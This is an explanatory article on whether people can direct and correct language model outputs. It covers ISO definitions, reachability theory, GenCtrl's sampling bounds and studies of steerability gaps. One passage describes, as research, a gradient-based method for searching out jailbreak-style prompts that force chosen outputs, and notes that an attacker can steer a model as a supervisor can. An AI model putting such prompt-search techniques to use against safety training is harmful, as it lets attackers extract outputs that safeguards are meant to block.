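# Controllability of language model outputs: can human supervisors direct and correct what a model produces?

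## What does it mean to control what a language model writes?

The controllability of a language model is the degree to which its supervisor can get the output they intend, correct it when it is wrong, and stop or redirect the system. A language model is a program that produces text by prediction, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The supervisor is whoever answers for the output and can instruct the model and accept, change or reject what it produces. Ergonomists, linguists, control theorists and AI safety researchers all study controllability, but they use the word to mean different things. Two international standards also define it differently from each other.

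A simple example shows the differences. A housing official has to write to a tenant whose benefit will fall by 40 pounds a month from 1 March, and who has one month to appeal. The letter must be short, plain and accurate. A model will draft it, and the official will be responsible for what it says.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

The official types a request, the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. What follows, as Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, describe it, is a calculation that repeats. The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole letter is therefore a product:

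P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the letter, and each factor depends on everything before it.

Most products choose each token partly at random, favoring the more likely ones. This is the main reason the same prompt can produce different letters. If a second run has a 98 percent chance of matching the first at each token, given that it has matched so far, two 150-token letters will be identical only about 5 percent of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰). An early difference also matters more than a late one. For example, a draft that opens with "Unfortunately" is more likely to continue apologetically.

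A developer can turn off the random draw by always taking the most probable token. The output may still vary because the provider may have updated the model, or the product may have placed other material in front of the prompt (earlier messages, stored preferences, documents it has looked up). Rounding differences between computers can also change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. A prompt that worked one day will therefore probably work the next, but this isn't guaranteed.

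The model's calculation has no step that compares the date in the letter with the date in the tenant's file. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models have no built-in way to verify whether their outputs are correct. Developers have since given many models access to search engines and records, which helps when the model looks up the right record and copies it accurately.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps instead of only writing text. Software carries out part of the model's output as a command and feeds the result back as new input, and the model then produces the next command. In *Human-Centered LLM*, a 2026 handbook chapter, Di Fede, Alrabie and Andolina describe this as putting the model in charge of the flow and logic of a task. A chatbot leaves a draft on the official's screen, but an agent could open the case file, write the letter, find the tenant's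 address and send it. A mistake in the letter would then reach the tenant before anyone had checked it.

### Who can shape the output, and by what means

Developers control what a model writes mainly through training. In pre-training, the model learns from web pages, books and encyclopedias. According to Di Fede and colleagues, post-training starts with examples of instructions paired with good answers and usually goes on to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several outputs, a second model learns from the rankings to predict which output people would prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, needs far fewer human rankings because another model evaluates and revises the outputs according to a written list of principles. Developers can also edit the training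 data. Ji and colleagues cite a study in which filtering the data made harmful text less likely but also lowered the model's scores on standard tests.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, sort the methods used in addition to training by where they act. Constrained generation influences the choice of tokens by raising or lowering their probabilities or ruling out some continuations. Other methods change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the next token. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that is associated with some property, such as truthfulness, and shift the activations in that direction. Filters screen the prompt before the model receives it, or the finished text before the user sees it.

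Most of these methods are used to block bad output. At the end of 2023, Ji and colleagues, writing about hate speech, misinformation and help for criminals, judged them to be "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". The official has a different problem, since a toxicity filter won't catch a wrong date in a polite letter. The official also can't retrain the model or access its activations.

A supervisor can still instruct the model, edit its draft, choose among several drafts, limit what it may do without asking, and stop it. Di Fede and colleagues observe that plain-language instruction removes much of the old difficulty of operating software but leaves people with the new one of putting what they want into a prompt that works. The design patterns they recommend include offering several outputs for one prompt and letting people edit results directly. European law assumes that a supervisor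 has means like these. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, summarises the five abilities listed in Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. The last two are actions the overseer takes on the system, but the first three depend on what the overseer knows and notices, which a button can't provide.

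### Five senses of the word

**Directing the dialogue.** The ergonomic sense of controllability is much older than language models. It appeared in ISO 9241-10, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). As *Quality of human-computer interaction*, a survey of hospital software in Germany, paraphrases it, a dialogue is controllable if the user can start it and influence its direction and speed until they reach their aim. The successor is ISO 9241-110, whose second edition ISO reviewed in 2025 and kept in force. According to ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), a controllable system "allows the user to maintain control of the user interface and the interactions", including their speed, sequence and individualization. Its detailed recommendations cover interruption by the user, flexibility and individualization.

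The official's chatbot could do very well under all three headings and still produce a letter that gives the wrong month. It stops when the official presses stop, lets them go back a step, and saves the office's preference for dates written in full, but none of the headings concerns whether the result is right. "The interactions" could be read broadly to cover content, and the previous edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2006), gives some support for this in a note that defines dialogue as both the form and the meaning of the exchange. The neighbouring principle on errors deals with "use errors", and ISO expressly excludes unexpected results that come from a malfunction of the system. The standard therefore doesn't clearly cover a model's factual mistakes, and its scope in any case leaves out the specifics of AI features.

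People who use chatbots seem to feel the difference between steering a conversation and shaping its content. In *Perceived control and immersion in AI chatbot interaction*, Wang, Li and Zhang (2026) surveyed 338 users and treated feeling in control of the conversation's flow as separate from feeling in control of what the chatbot writes. Users who reported more of one feeling also tended to report more of the other. The survey did not check any outputs, so it does not show whether those users really had more influence on the content. It does suggest a risk that an official who finds the tool pleasant to steer will overestimate their control over the letter.

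**Meeting requested attributes.** Specialists in controllable text generation ask whether the output has the requested properties, such as a topic, style or sentiment. For the letter, the official might ask for at most 120 words, everyday vocabulary and a neutral tone. This kind of control is convenient to measure because a program can count the words, and a readability formula or a second model can grade the vocabulary and tone. Accuracy is harder to measure this way, because someone has to open the file to confirm that 1 March is the right date. A system could therefore meet every requested attribute and still misinform the tenant. Attributes can also conflict, as when the model meets the 120-word limit by dropping the sentence about the appeal.

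**Reachability.** Control theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with steering systems through their inputs. It can be used to study whether any permitted input would produce the intended output. The reachable set contains all outputs that some permitted input can produce from a given starting context. The controllable set contains those that can be reached from every starting context, or from a stated share of them. Both sets depend on which inputs are permitted. If the official may paste in a finished letter and ask the model to repeat it, almost any letter is reachable, but the model has contributed nothing. Limiting the official to, say, thirty words of instruction makes reachability a meaningful test of control.

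Even then, the official may never get a reachable letter, because they have no way of knowing which thirty words would produce it. A large reachable set also does not protect the tenant, because it includes letters that omit the right of appeal as well as letters that state it.

**Steerability** is how close a person with a specific goal can bring the output to that goal in practice. If the official asks for a slightly shorter letter and gets one half as long, that is miscalibration, a change in the right direction but of the wrong size. If they ask for plainer words and the new draft leaves out the deadline, that is a side effect, a change to something they did not ask to change. A test of attributes might pass both drafts because each does the one thing requested, but steerability depends on how close the draft is to the whole letter the official had in mind. After five rounds of requests,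 it may be no closer than it was after one.

**Intervention by an outside party.** The other standard is ISO/IEC TS 8200, which ISO published in 2024 together with the International Electrotechnical Commission. In ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), controllability is the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". Two conditions must hold:

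- the system can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it;
- the system can accept the controller's instructions and carry them out, and its state changes as a result.

ISO/IEC distinguish controllability in TS 8200 from "user controllability", which another of their standards treats as part of usability and which emphasizes the interface. TS 8200 is more about the functions that make control possible at all.

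The letter has three obvious states: in draft, awaiting approval and sent. An agent that waits for approval, shows clearly that it is waiting and obeys a stop command meets both conditions, even if all its drafts are bad. For the first condition, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls for information that lets people decide whether and how to intervene and foresee the effects, and for a display that always makes clear how the human and the system share control. Timing matters for the second condition because, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes, no local control can reverse a message once it has gone out, so it makes sense to check before sending.

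ISO/IEC recommend that designers define states that qualified people can observe and that the system can enter through a set of defined operations. This suits states such as "draft" and "sent" far better than it suits the wording of a sentence. Under TS 8200, the controller can be any authorized human or other external agent, including another program. If only the housing office's IT department can halt the agent, the system still counts as controllable, even though the official whose name is on the letter cannot stop it.

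Li and colleagues use the word in a related but more demanding way. They want a deployed system to yield to runtime authority, meaning the power to halt, override, redirect or constrain it while it is running, even when yielding conflicts with finishing its task. They also want the system to stay useful when nobody exercises that power.

The senses come apart in both directions, as three imaginary systems for the housing office show.

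| System | Directing the dialogue | Requested attributes | Reachability | Steerability | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that the official can stop and restart at will, but whose drafts run to two pages unless the official dictates the text | Yes | No | Yes, by dictation | No | Yes |
| A form-letter program that turns each case file into one short, plain letter, which the official can only release or hold back | Barely | Only length and plainness | No, for any other wording | No | Yes |
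| An agent that nearly always writes the letter the official had in mind, and sends it at once | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A vendor could truthfully call any of the three "controllable", so a buyer should ask in which sense.

### Control, alignment and capability

Most officials would probably be content with the form-letter program, because its letters are usually what they need. Good default behavior like this is the concern of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human values or intentions. Alignment concerns what a system tends to do when nobody is steering it, whereas controllability is about how it responds to steering. The program fails in unusual cases, such as when a tenant with two claims needs an extra sentence of explanation, because the official cannot add one. Li and colleagues make the same distinction for agents, arguing that good tendencies do not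 guarantee that a system stops when told to.

More control for the supervisor is not always better for the person who receives the letter. Suppose the office wants fewer appeals, and the official tells the model to leave out the tenant's right to one. A perfectly steerable model would do so, but a model trained to avoid misleading people might object or refuse, which would reduce the supervisor's control. Developers build in some refusals on purpose, so a low score for controllability may reflect either a decision by the developer or a defect.

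Capability, meaning what the system can produce at all, whoever is asking, is another separate matter. If a model cannot work out from a confusing case file which of two dates applies, rewording the request for an accurate letter is unlikely to help. Failures of capability and control look alike to the official, who gets a wrong date in both cases, but a simple check often distinguishes them. The official can put the correct date in the prompt and ask again. If the new draft has the right date, the model had probably failed to find it in the file. If the draft still has the wrong date, the official has a control problem.

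## How can controllability be defined and measured mathematically?

Putting the correct date in the prompt and asking again tests one instruction on one case file. Control theorists ask more broadly which outputs the permitted instructions can produce, and from which starting points. Researchers have applied this question to language models since 2023. One group concluded that people can steer a well-trained model to any meaning, while another found small models that did not reliably give both odd and even numbers on request. The groups disagree largely because they permit different instructions, count different things as outputs and set different standards for success.

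### State, input and output

The state of a system is everything about it that affects what it will do next. For a language model, that is the text in its context: earlier messages, the case file and whatever it has written so far. The input is what the supervisor adds, usually a prompt. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also covers control through a model's parameters and activations. The output is whatever the supervisor wants to control, which may be the whole letter, its next word or just its length.

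In symbols, xₜ is the state after t turns, uₜ is the input at that point and yₜ is the output:

xₜ₊₁ = φ(xₜ, uₜ)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

The function φ stands for the model, including the way the software picks tokens, and h is the measurement. If the output is length, h counts words. The reachable set from a starting context x₀ is then

R(x₀) = {y : some permitted sequence of inputs leads from x₀ to y}

and the controllable set is what the reachable sets of all starting contexts have in common:

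C = ⋂ R(x₀), taken over every starting context x₀

Suppose the official has three case files and wants to control the length of the letter the model writes. The official can get a short or medium letter from a simple file, any of the three lengths from an ordinary file, and a medium or long letter from a complicated file. Each length is reachable from at least one file, but the controllable set contains only "medium" because no other length is reachable from all three.

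### Can a prompt reach any meaning?

With random token choice, almost any text has some tiny chance of following almost any prompt, so a definition that asked only for a possibility would make nearly everything reachable. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked for near-certainty instead. In their definition, a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence s, there is a starting text u such that

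P(the model writes s | u) ≈ 1

within a limited number of steps. They begin with a user who chooses only the first token, then allow longer prompts and several turns of conversation.

Soatto and colleagues are mainly interested in meanings, not exact wordings. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier trained on human judgments treats as equivalent. For example, "You have one month to appeal" and "Appeals must reach us within a month" would probably share a meaning. But people don't always agree. In four datasets of people's votes between pairs of answers, Soatto and colleagues found about as much disagreement, on average, as a three-to-one split would produce.

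The conclusion that models are controllable depends on strong assumptions. Soatto and colleagues call a sentence meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of sentences on the internet, and they call a model "well-trained" if every sentence it produces with more than some minimum probability is meaningful. They infer that a well-trained model can reach every meaningful sentence, but their formal definition doesn't guarantee this, because a model that only ever wrote "Good morning" would count as well-trained.

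They must also postulate that the model effectively matches meanings one to one, so that a person can work backwards from a desired meaning to a prompt that produces it. They call this the "most fragile element" of their analysis and see no feasible way to test it, because a test would require an enormous search.

Soatto and colleagues then derive a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation. The necessary condition is that, for any recent text and any chosen token, some change to the earlier text makes that token come next. The sufficient condition is that, with all other text fixed, each choice of one particular token produces a different next token. Ordinary models almost certainly fail the sufficient condition, because changing one word in the middle of a case file often leaves the model's next word unchanged. The experiments tested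 whether models can judge meaning and did not test whether anyone can steer them. For example, GPT-3's judgments of helpfulness agreed with human preferences in 75.0 percent of cases, compared with 75.5 percent for the best dedicated model.

Later theory supports part of the postulate. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that GPT-style models are almost always surjective, meaning that every output has at least one input that produces it. "Almost always" means for all settings of the model's parameters except a set so small that training is very unlikely to land in it. If a model is surjective, safety training cannot make a harmful output impossible in principle. But the proofs treat inputs as vectors whose entries can take any value, while someone typing a prompt can only choose from a finite list of tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that even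 when a suitable input exists, finding it may take more computation than is feasible.

If anyone who writes prompts really can reach any meaning, the supervisor has no special hold over the model. An attacker has the same power, and so, presumably, does the author of any document that the software copies into the prompt. Mathematics can't settle who ought to have it, but Soatto and colleagues do describe what a designer could do. Since a filter may act too late, the designer can add a control signal v of their own:

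xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ)

A standing instruction to "be nice" is a simple example of v. Ideally, v would keep an attacker away from toxic text for as many turns as possible while changing ordinary conversations as little as possible. Soatto and colleagues don't expect a computationally tractable solution for today's models without simplifying assumptions. They also argue that models should be trained on plenty of toxic text, because an attacker has more ways to get toxic text from a model that recognizes it poorly.

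### Which next words can a short prompt produce?

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences and measured reachability directly. The model always took its most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one result. Full controllability would mean that every possible sequence of tokens is reachable from every starting context. This is impossible with short prompts because there are too few of them. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are 65,536¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 65,536¹⁵⁰ texts of 150 tokens, so ten-token prompts can reach almost none of those texts. Since almost all 150-token texts are gibberish, it is more useful to ask what share of a chosen set of outputs is reachable.

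This is the idea behind k-ε controllability. Let Rᵏ(x₀) be the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can produce from x₀. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of starting contexts and target outputs if, for a pair (x₀, y) drawn from it at random,

Pr(y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

For example, if ten tokens are enough for 97 of 100 targets, the model is k-ε controllable on that dataset with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

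Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prompt can do to self-attention, the part of the model in which tokens exchange information. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors that come from all the tokens it can draw on. Some of these belong to the prompt and some to the fixed context, so the result is a sum of two pulls. If the context pulls away from the target, the prompt has to cancel the sideways part of that pull, and each prompt token can contribute only so much. Let sᵢ be the sideways pull at position i when there is no prompt. The target is unreachable with k prompt tokens if, at any position,

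sᵢ > k γᵢ, where γᵢ = (e^α / gᵢ) σᵥ Mᵤ and α = σ_q σ_key Mᵤ Mₓ / √d_key

Mᵤ and Mₓ are the greatest lengths of the prompt and context vectors. The three σ terms are the most that the layer's query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector, and d_key is the number of entries in a key vector. The term gᵢ grows with the context's attention to itself, which leaves less for the prompt. If sᵢ is 1.5 and γᵢ is 0.2, no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can work, because 7 × 0.2 is 1.4. With eight tokens the limit is 1.6, so the theorem no longer excludes the target, but that doesn't prove that a suitable prompt exists. The theorem covers only a single attention layer, while a real model stacks many with other calculations in between.

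Bhargava and colleagues tested whether a prompt of up to ten tokens, placed in front of a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, could make the model produce a chosen next token.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

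Some of the model's least likely next tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so a low probability does little to prevent an unwanted output. When the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia text, each extra prompt token reduced the share of failures by a roughly constant factor.

A program wrote all of these prompts. For prompts of up to three tokens, it worked backwards and tried every token in the vocabulary at each step. For longer prompts, it used a method other researchers had developed for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It started with random tokens. In each of 34 rounds, it used the model's gradients to pick promising replacements, tested 768 variants and kept the best. This took about two minutes per target for the 7-billion-parameter models on a data-center processor, and the resulting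 prompts didn't have to make sense to a reader.

The official can't see a commercial model's gradients. The program also needs to know the target token in advance, and an official who knew the next word could type it themselves. So the high percentages show how responsive the models are to their inputs, but they are weak evidence of how well a person could direct them. They are also minimum figures, because the search may have missed prompts that work. The targets were single tokens, and a prompt that produces the right first word of a letter may not produce the right second word.

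### Dialogue as a control process

The official cares more about the tone of a letter than about one particular token, and can reply if the first draft is wrong. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, developed a method for this situation at Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford. They treat a dialogue as a control process in which the model's reply depends on everything so far:

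xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

The starting context x₀ is the opening of the conversation, each u is a user's message, and h turns the reply into a measurement, such as a formality score between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a black box, only sending it messages and measuring the replies, so their method also works for image generators.

Text consists of separate tokens, so the scores a model can reach are separate points with gaps between them. Asking whether a formality of exactly 0.3333 is reachable makes little sense, so the method quantises the outputs by dividing the range into bins. With a tolerance of γ = 0.1, the formality scale has ten bins.

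The method then draws inputs at random from a distribution the analyst chooses and feeds them to the model. A bin counts as reachable if at least a fraction p of those inputs lead to it. This test is much stricter than that of Bhargava and colleagues, because one successful prompt among billions would not be enough.

How many samples does it take to find every such bin? A single sample misses a given bin with probability at most 1 − p, and m samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ_R, the analyst needs

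m ≥ ln(δ_R / N) / ln(1 − p)

and never fewer than N samples. This is GenCtrl's first theorem. To check it, Cheng and colleagues used 10,000 replies from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, as a stand-in for the truth. The theorem asked for 104 samples where about 40 were enough, so it is cautious by a factor of about 2.5.

The other theorem concerns starting contexts. Demanding that a bin be reachable from every possible context would be too strict, so Cheng and colleagues define the α-controllable set:

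C^α = {bins that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting contexts}

The algorithm estimates this set as follows:

1. Draw k starting contexts at random.
2. From each one, run m dialogues with random inputs and record which bins they reach.
3. Keep only the bins that the dialogues reached from all k contexts.

A bin that is reachable from less than a share 1 − α of contexts survives all k rounds with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. The theorem makes this small enough by requiring

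k ≥ ln(ε δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

where ε is the tolerated error from bins that don't belong and δ_C is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ. The exponent k is there because all k reachable sets have to be complete.

### A worked example

Take ten bins of formality, with p = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = δ_C = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001. For each starting context,

m ≥ ln(0.001 / 10) / ln(0.95) = 179.6, so 180 samples

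and the number of contexts is

k ≥ ln(0.05 × 0.05) / ln(0.9) = 56.9, so 57 contexts

The test therefore takes 180 × 57 = 10,260 dialogues. The overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷ = 0.897, or about 90 percent.

A δ_R as small as 0.001 is useful because the errors accumulate over 57 contexts. If δ_R were 0.05, each context would need only 104 samples, for a total of 5,928 dialogues, but the overall confidence would be 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5 percent. Lowering δ_R to 0.001 requires 73 percent more dialogues and raises the overall confidence to about 90 percent.

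The intersection in step 3 can discard bins that belong in the α-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate never leaves one out. A bin that is reachable from 95 percent of contexts belongs in the set when α is 0.1, but its chance of surviving 57 rounds is 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5 percent. One of their own examples has the same problem. It has four starting contexts and four sentence lengths, and each length is reachable from exactly three of the contexts. All four lengths belong in the set when α is 0.25, but if each context misses a different length, the intersection of the four reachable sets is empty.

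To have an even chance of remaining after 57 rounds, a bin must be reachable from almost 99 percent of contexts, so a finding that a model is controllable is stronger evidence than a finding that it isn't. A fairer method would count how many contexts reach each bin and keep the bins reached from more than 90 percent of them.

### What GenCtrl found

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) for a story with a given formality, such as 25.65 percent. A separate neural network scored the story's formality. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic reply that said whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Each dialogue ran for up to five turns, with α = 0.1 and an overall confidence of 95 percent.

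Without examples, none of the models covered the full range of formality within five turns, and all tended towards formal text. With five examples of different formality in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen and Gemma did better after one turn with examples than after five turns of feedback without them, while SmolLM3 did worse.

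Feedback didn't reliably bring the models closer to the target. Scores often overshot, going from too informal to too formal or the reverse, even though the model was given the exact numbers. When feedback did work, it worked quickly. In the dialogue with a target of 25.65 percent, Qwen3-4B first scored 12.27 and then 25.24. But with a target of 96.31 percent, its first answer scored 99.72 and the later ones stayed at about 99.6. The model kept changing the last words of one stiff sentence and ended with a version it had already tried.

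The same three models also had to produce strings of 1 to 10 characters, sentences with a given average word length, and odd or even numbers. The table gives the share of the requested range in the estimated controllable set, with five examples and after five turns.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Less than full | 100% | 100% |
| String length | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
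| Average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Odd or even number | Less than full | 100% | Less than full |

No model did best on every task. Some failures probably come from the strictness of the intersection. SmolLM3, for example, usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but if it never gave one of the two in a few contexts, that answer would drop out of the set. In the word-length task, the models did worst on long words, but the task was flawed because its example of a ten-letter average, "Stop redistribution!", averages nine.

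Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples. They give the number of turns as five in the text and one in a caption. Larger models covered more of the formality range, but most of the gain in accuracy was among the smaller models. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that always wrote text of formality 0.5 would also miss by 0.25, although it would cover only a small part of the range, and one that chose formality at random would miss by 0.33. With five examples, the much smaller Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09, so examples seem to have helped more than size.

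Part of the error may also come from the scale. "25.65 percent formal" has no agreed meaning, so the model has to predict how the scoring network will score its text. Examples give it some information about the scoring. Length in characters can simply be counted, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B mostly produced the length the prompt requested.

Image generators had similar problems. Cheng and colleagues requested between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, for 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, missed the requested number by a median of 3.5 objects, compared with about 7 for random counts. Its counts still had a correlation above 0.9 with the requested numbers. Models were worse at placing an object in a requested position than at counting, and tended to put it in the center.

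The color saturation test shows most clearly why a large controllable set isn't enough. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images across the whole range, so both counted as controllable. But the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A supervisor could get any saturation by asking repeatedly, but would have little control over the saturation of each image.

### How far the results carry over

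GenCtrl's guarantees hold only for the inputs, measurement and starting contexts used in the test, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A result for one prompt template doesn't cover a reworded template. The test's conversation openings had nothing to do with formality, whereas the official's case files will affect the letter's tone and length. The automatic feedback was also more exact than most people could give, so the results don't show how well real users would steer the same models.

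Another limit is that controlling several attributes at once requires many more samples. If the official wants to control length, plainness and tone together, with ten bins for each, there are 1,000 combinations. At most 20 of them could each receive 5 percent of the samples, so covering all 1,000 would require a p of 0.001 or below. At 0.001, with the other settings of the worked example unchanged, the formulas require 13,809 samples per context and about 787,000 dialogues in all. Cheng and colleagues expect the actual number to be lower, because attributes tend to vary together, but they describe the problem as open.

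Finding rare outputs takes many samples for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst wants to know whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity score between 0 and 0.4, and ignores anything rarer than 1 in 1,000. The paper gives the sample size for a single context as 2,204, but its formula gives 5,073. The difference appears to come from mixing natural and base-10 logarithms.

All the language models in these measurements were small or are now old. Bhargava and colleagues tested models with up to 40 billion parameters, but those models date from 2023. GenCtrl tested models with up to 14 billion and, as The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* points out, left out frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. There seem to be few, if any, published estimates of controllable sets for larger models. The trend with size suggests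 that today's best models would do better on the simple tasks, and few people would expect them to fail at odd and even numbers. Their performance on formality is harder to predict, since accuracy there leveled off well before 14 billion parameters.

An organization can test its own system, because the GenCtrl software is open source and doesn't need access to the model's internals. The housing office could use real case files as starting contexts, the instructions its staff usually type as inputs, and word count as the measurement. To measure the accuracy of the dates as well, it would need a program that checks the dates in each letter against the case file.

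## How closely does the output follow what a person asks for?

A poor letter can come from a lack of capability or a lack of control. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separated these two problems. Their framework starts from how much a user values each possible output x, written r(x). Let X be all possible letters, S the letters the model can produce, and h the letter the official ends up with. The official's shortfall is the value of the best letter in X minus the value of h. Adding and subtracting the value of the best letter in S splits the shortfall in two:

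max r(X) − r(h) = [max r(X) − max r(S)] + [max r(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the best possible letter is worth 100 points to the official, the best one the model can write is worth 95, and the one the official gets is worth 70. The producibility gap is then 5 and the steerability gap is 25, so a model that can write better letters won't help much unless it is also easier to steer.

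Making a model less capable can make it easier to steer. The form-letter program has no steerability gap because it can write only one letter per case. Vafa and colleagues made an image generator easier to steer by limiting it to a few random seeds, the numbers that fix the random part of an image. People then got closer to their goals, but the generator could no longer match images from other models as closely.

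The split depends on what counts as producible. If S includes every letter that random token choice makes barely possible, the producibility gap is close to zero and nearly every failure counts as a failure of steering. Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem in their test by using goals that the model has actually produced:

1. The researchers take an output from the model.
2. They show it to a person, who tries to get the same model to produce it again.
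3. Other people judge how close the result is to the original.

The model has already produced the goal, so the producibility gap is zero and any remaining distance is a steerability gap.

### Can people reproduce what a model has already made?

In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images from ten image generators, with five attempts per image. Other people rated 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been "very satisfied" with only 10 percent.

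Practice helped only modestly. Raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51 percent for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74 percent for a generator called Photon-flash.

Some of this improvement probably came from having more tries. To test this, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o a person's first prompt and told it to write more detailed variations, without showing it the goal or any of the images. They compared the best result with the first one. With as many attempts as the person, GPT-4o achieved 52 percent of the person's improvement, and with 20 attempts, 87 percent. The 52 percent may not all be luck, since adding detail is a sensible strategy even for someone who can't see the goal.

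Both the participants' descriptions and the image generators contributed to the problem. Judges compared each first prompt with the goal and with the image it had produced, and 54 percent of the time they thought the prompt described the goal better. If the generators had followed their prompts closely, this figure should have been well below half.

In a smaller study of text, 62 people tried to get five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to turn an ordinary news headline into one of 118 goal headlines with a particular style and tone. Raters were very satisfied with the results 17 percent of the time (18 percent in the paper's appendix). They preferred the fifth attempt to the first only 47 percent of the time, so there was no sign that rewording the prompt helped.

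The text study was harder than ordinary use in two ways. Participants could not use words from the goal headline unless the original headline also contained them, because otherwise they could have dictated the answer. An official who wants the letter to say "1 March" can type "1 March". Participants also had to match one particular headline, while the official would accept many letters. The ban on words is more realistic for people who know roughly what they want but don't yet have the words for it.

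The language models all date from 2024, and few, if any, studies seem to have repeated this test on newer ones, so the low satisfaction rates may not apply to today's models. In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues got better results by letting people choose among suggested images instead of rewriting prompts.

### Miscalibration and side effects

A satisfaction rating doesn't show what went wrong. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this by treating texts as points in a space whose dimensions are attributes such as length and formality. Each attribute runs from 0 to 1. The source text is at z₀, the user's goal is at z\*, and the model's rewrite is at ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewrite:

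steering error = ‖z\* − ẑ‖

Chang and colleagues split this error into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (error along the requested change) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (error at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is relative to the size of the change the user asked for. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is relative to the size of the change the model made. All three measures are zero for a perfect rewrite.

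Suppose the first dimension is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The source is at (0.5, 0.5), and the user wants a harder text that is no more formal, at (0.8, 0.5). The model's rewrite is at (0.7, 0.7).

- The rewrite misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22.
- The user asked for a change of 0.3 in difficulty and got 0.2, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33.
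- The rewrite moved by √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 in total, and 0.2 of that was an unwanted change in formality, so the orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.28 = 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the change the user wanted and the change they got, so a score of 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees. Because it measures only direction, a small change in the wrong direction scores as badly as a large one, so readers need to consider the steering error as well.

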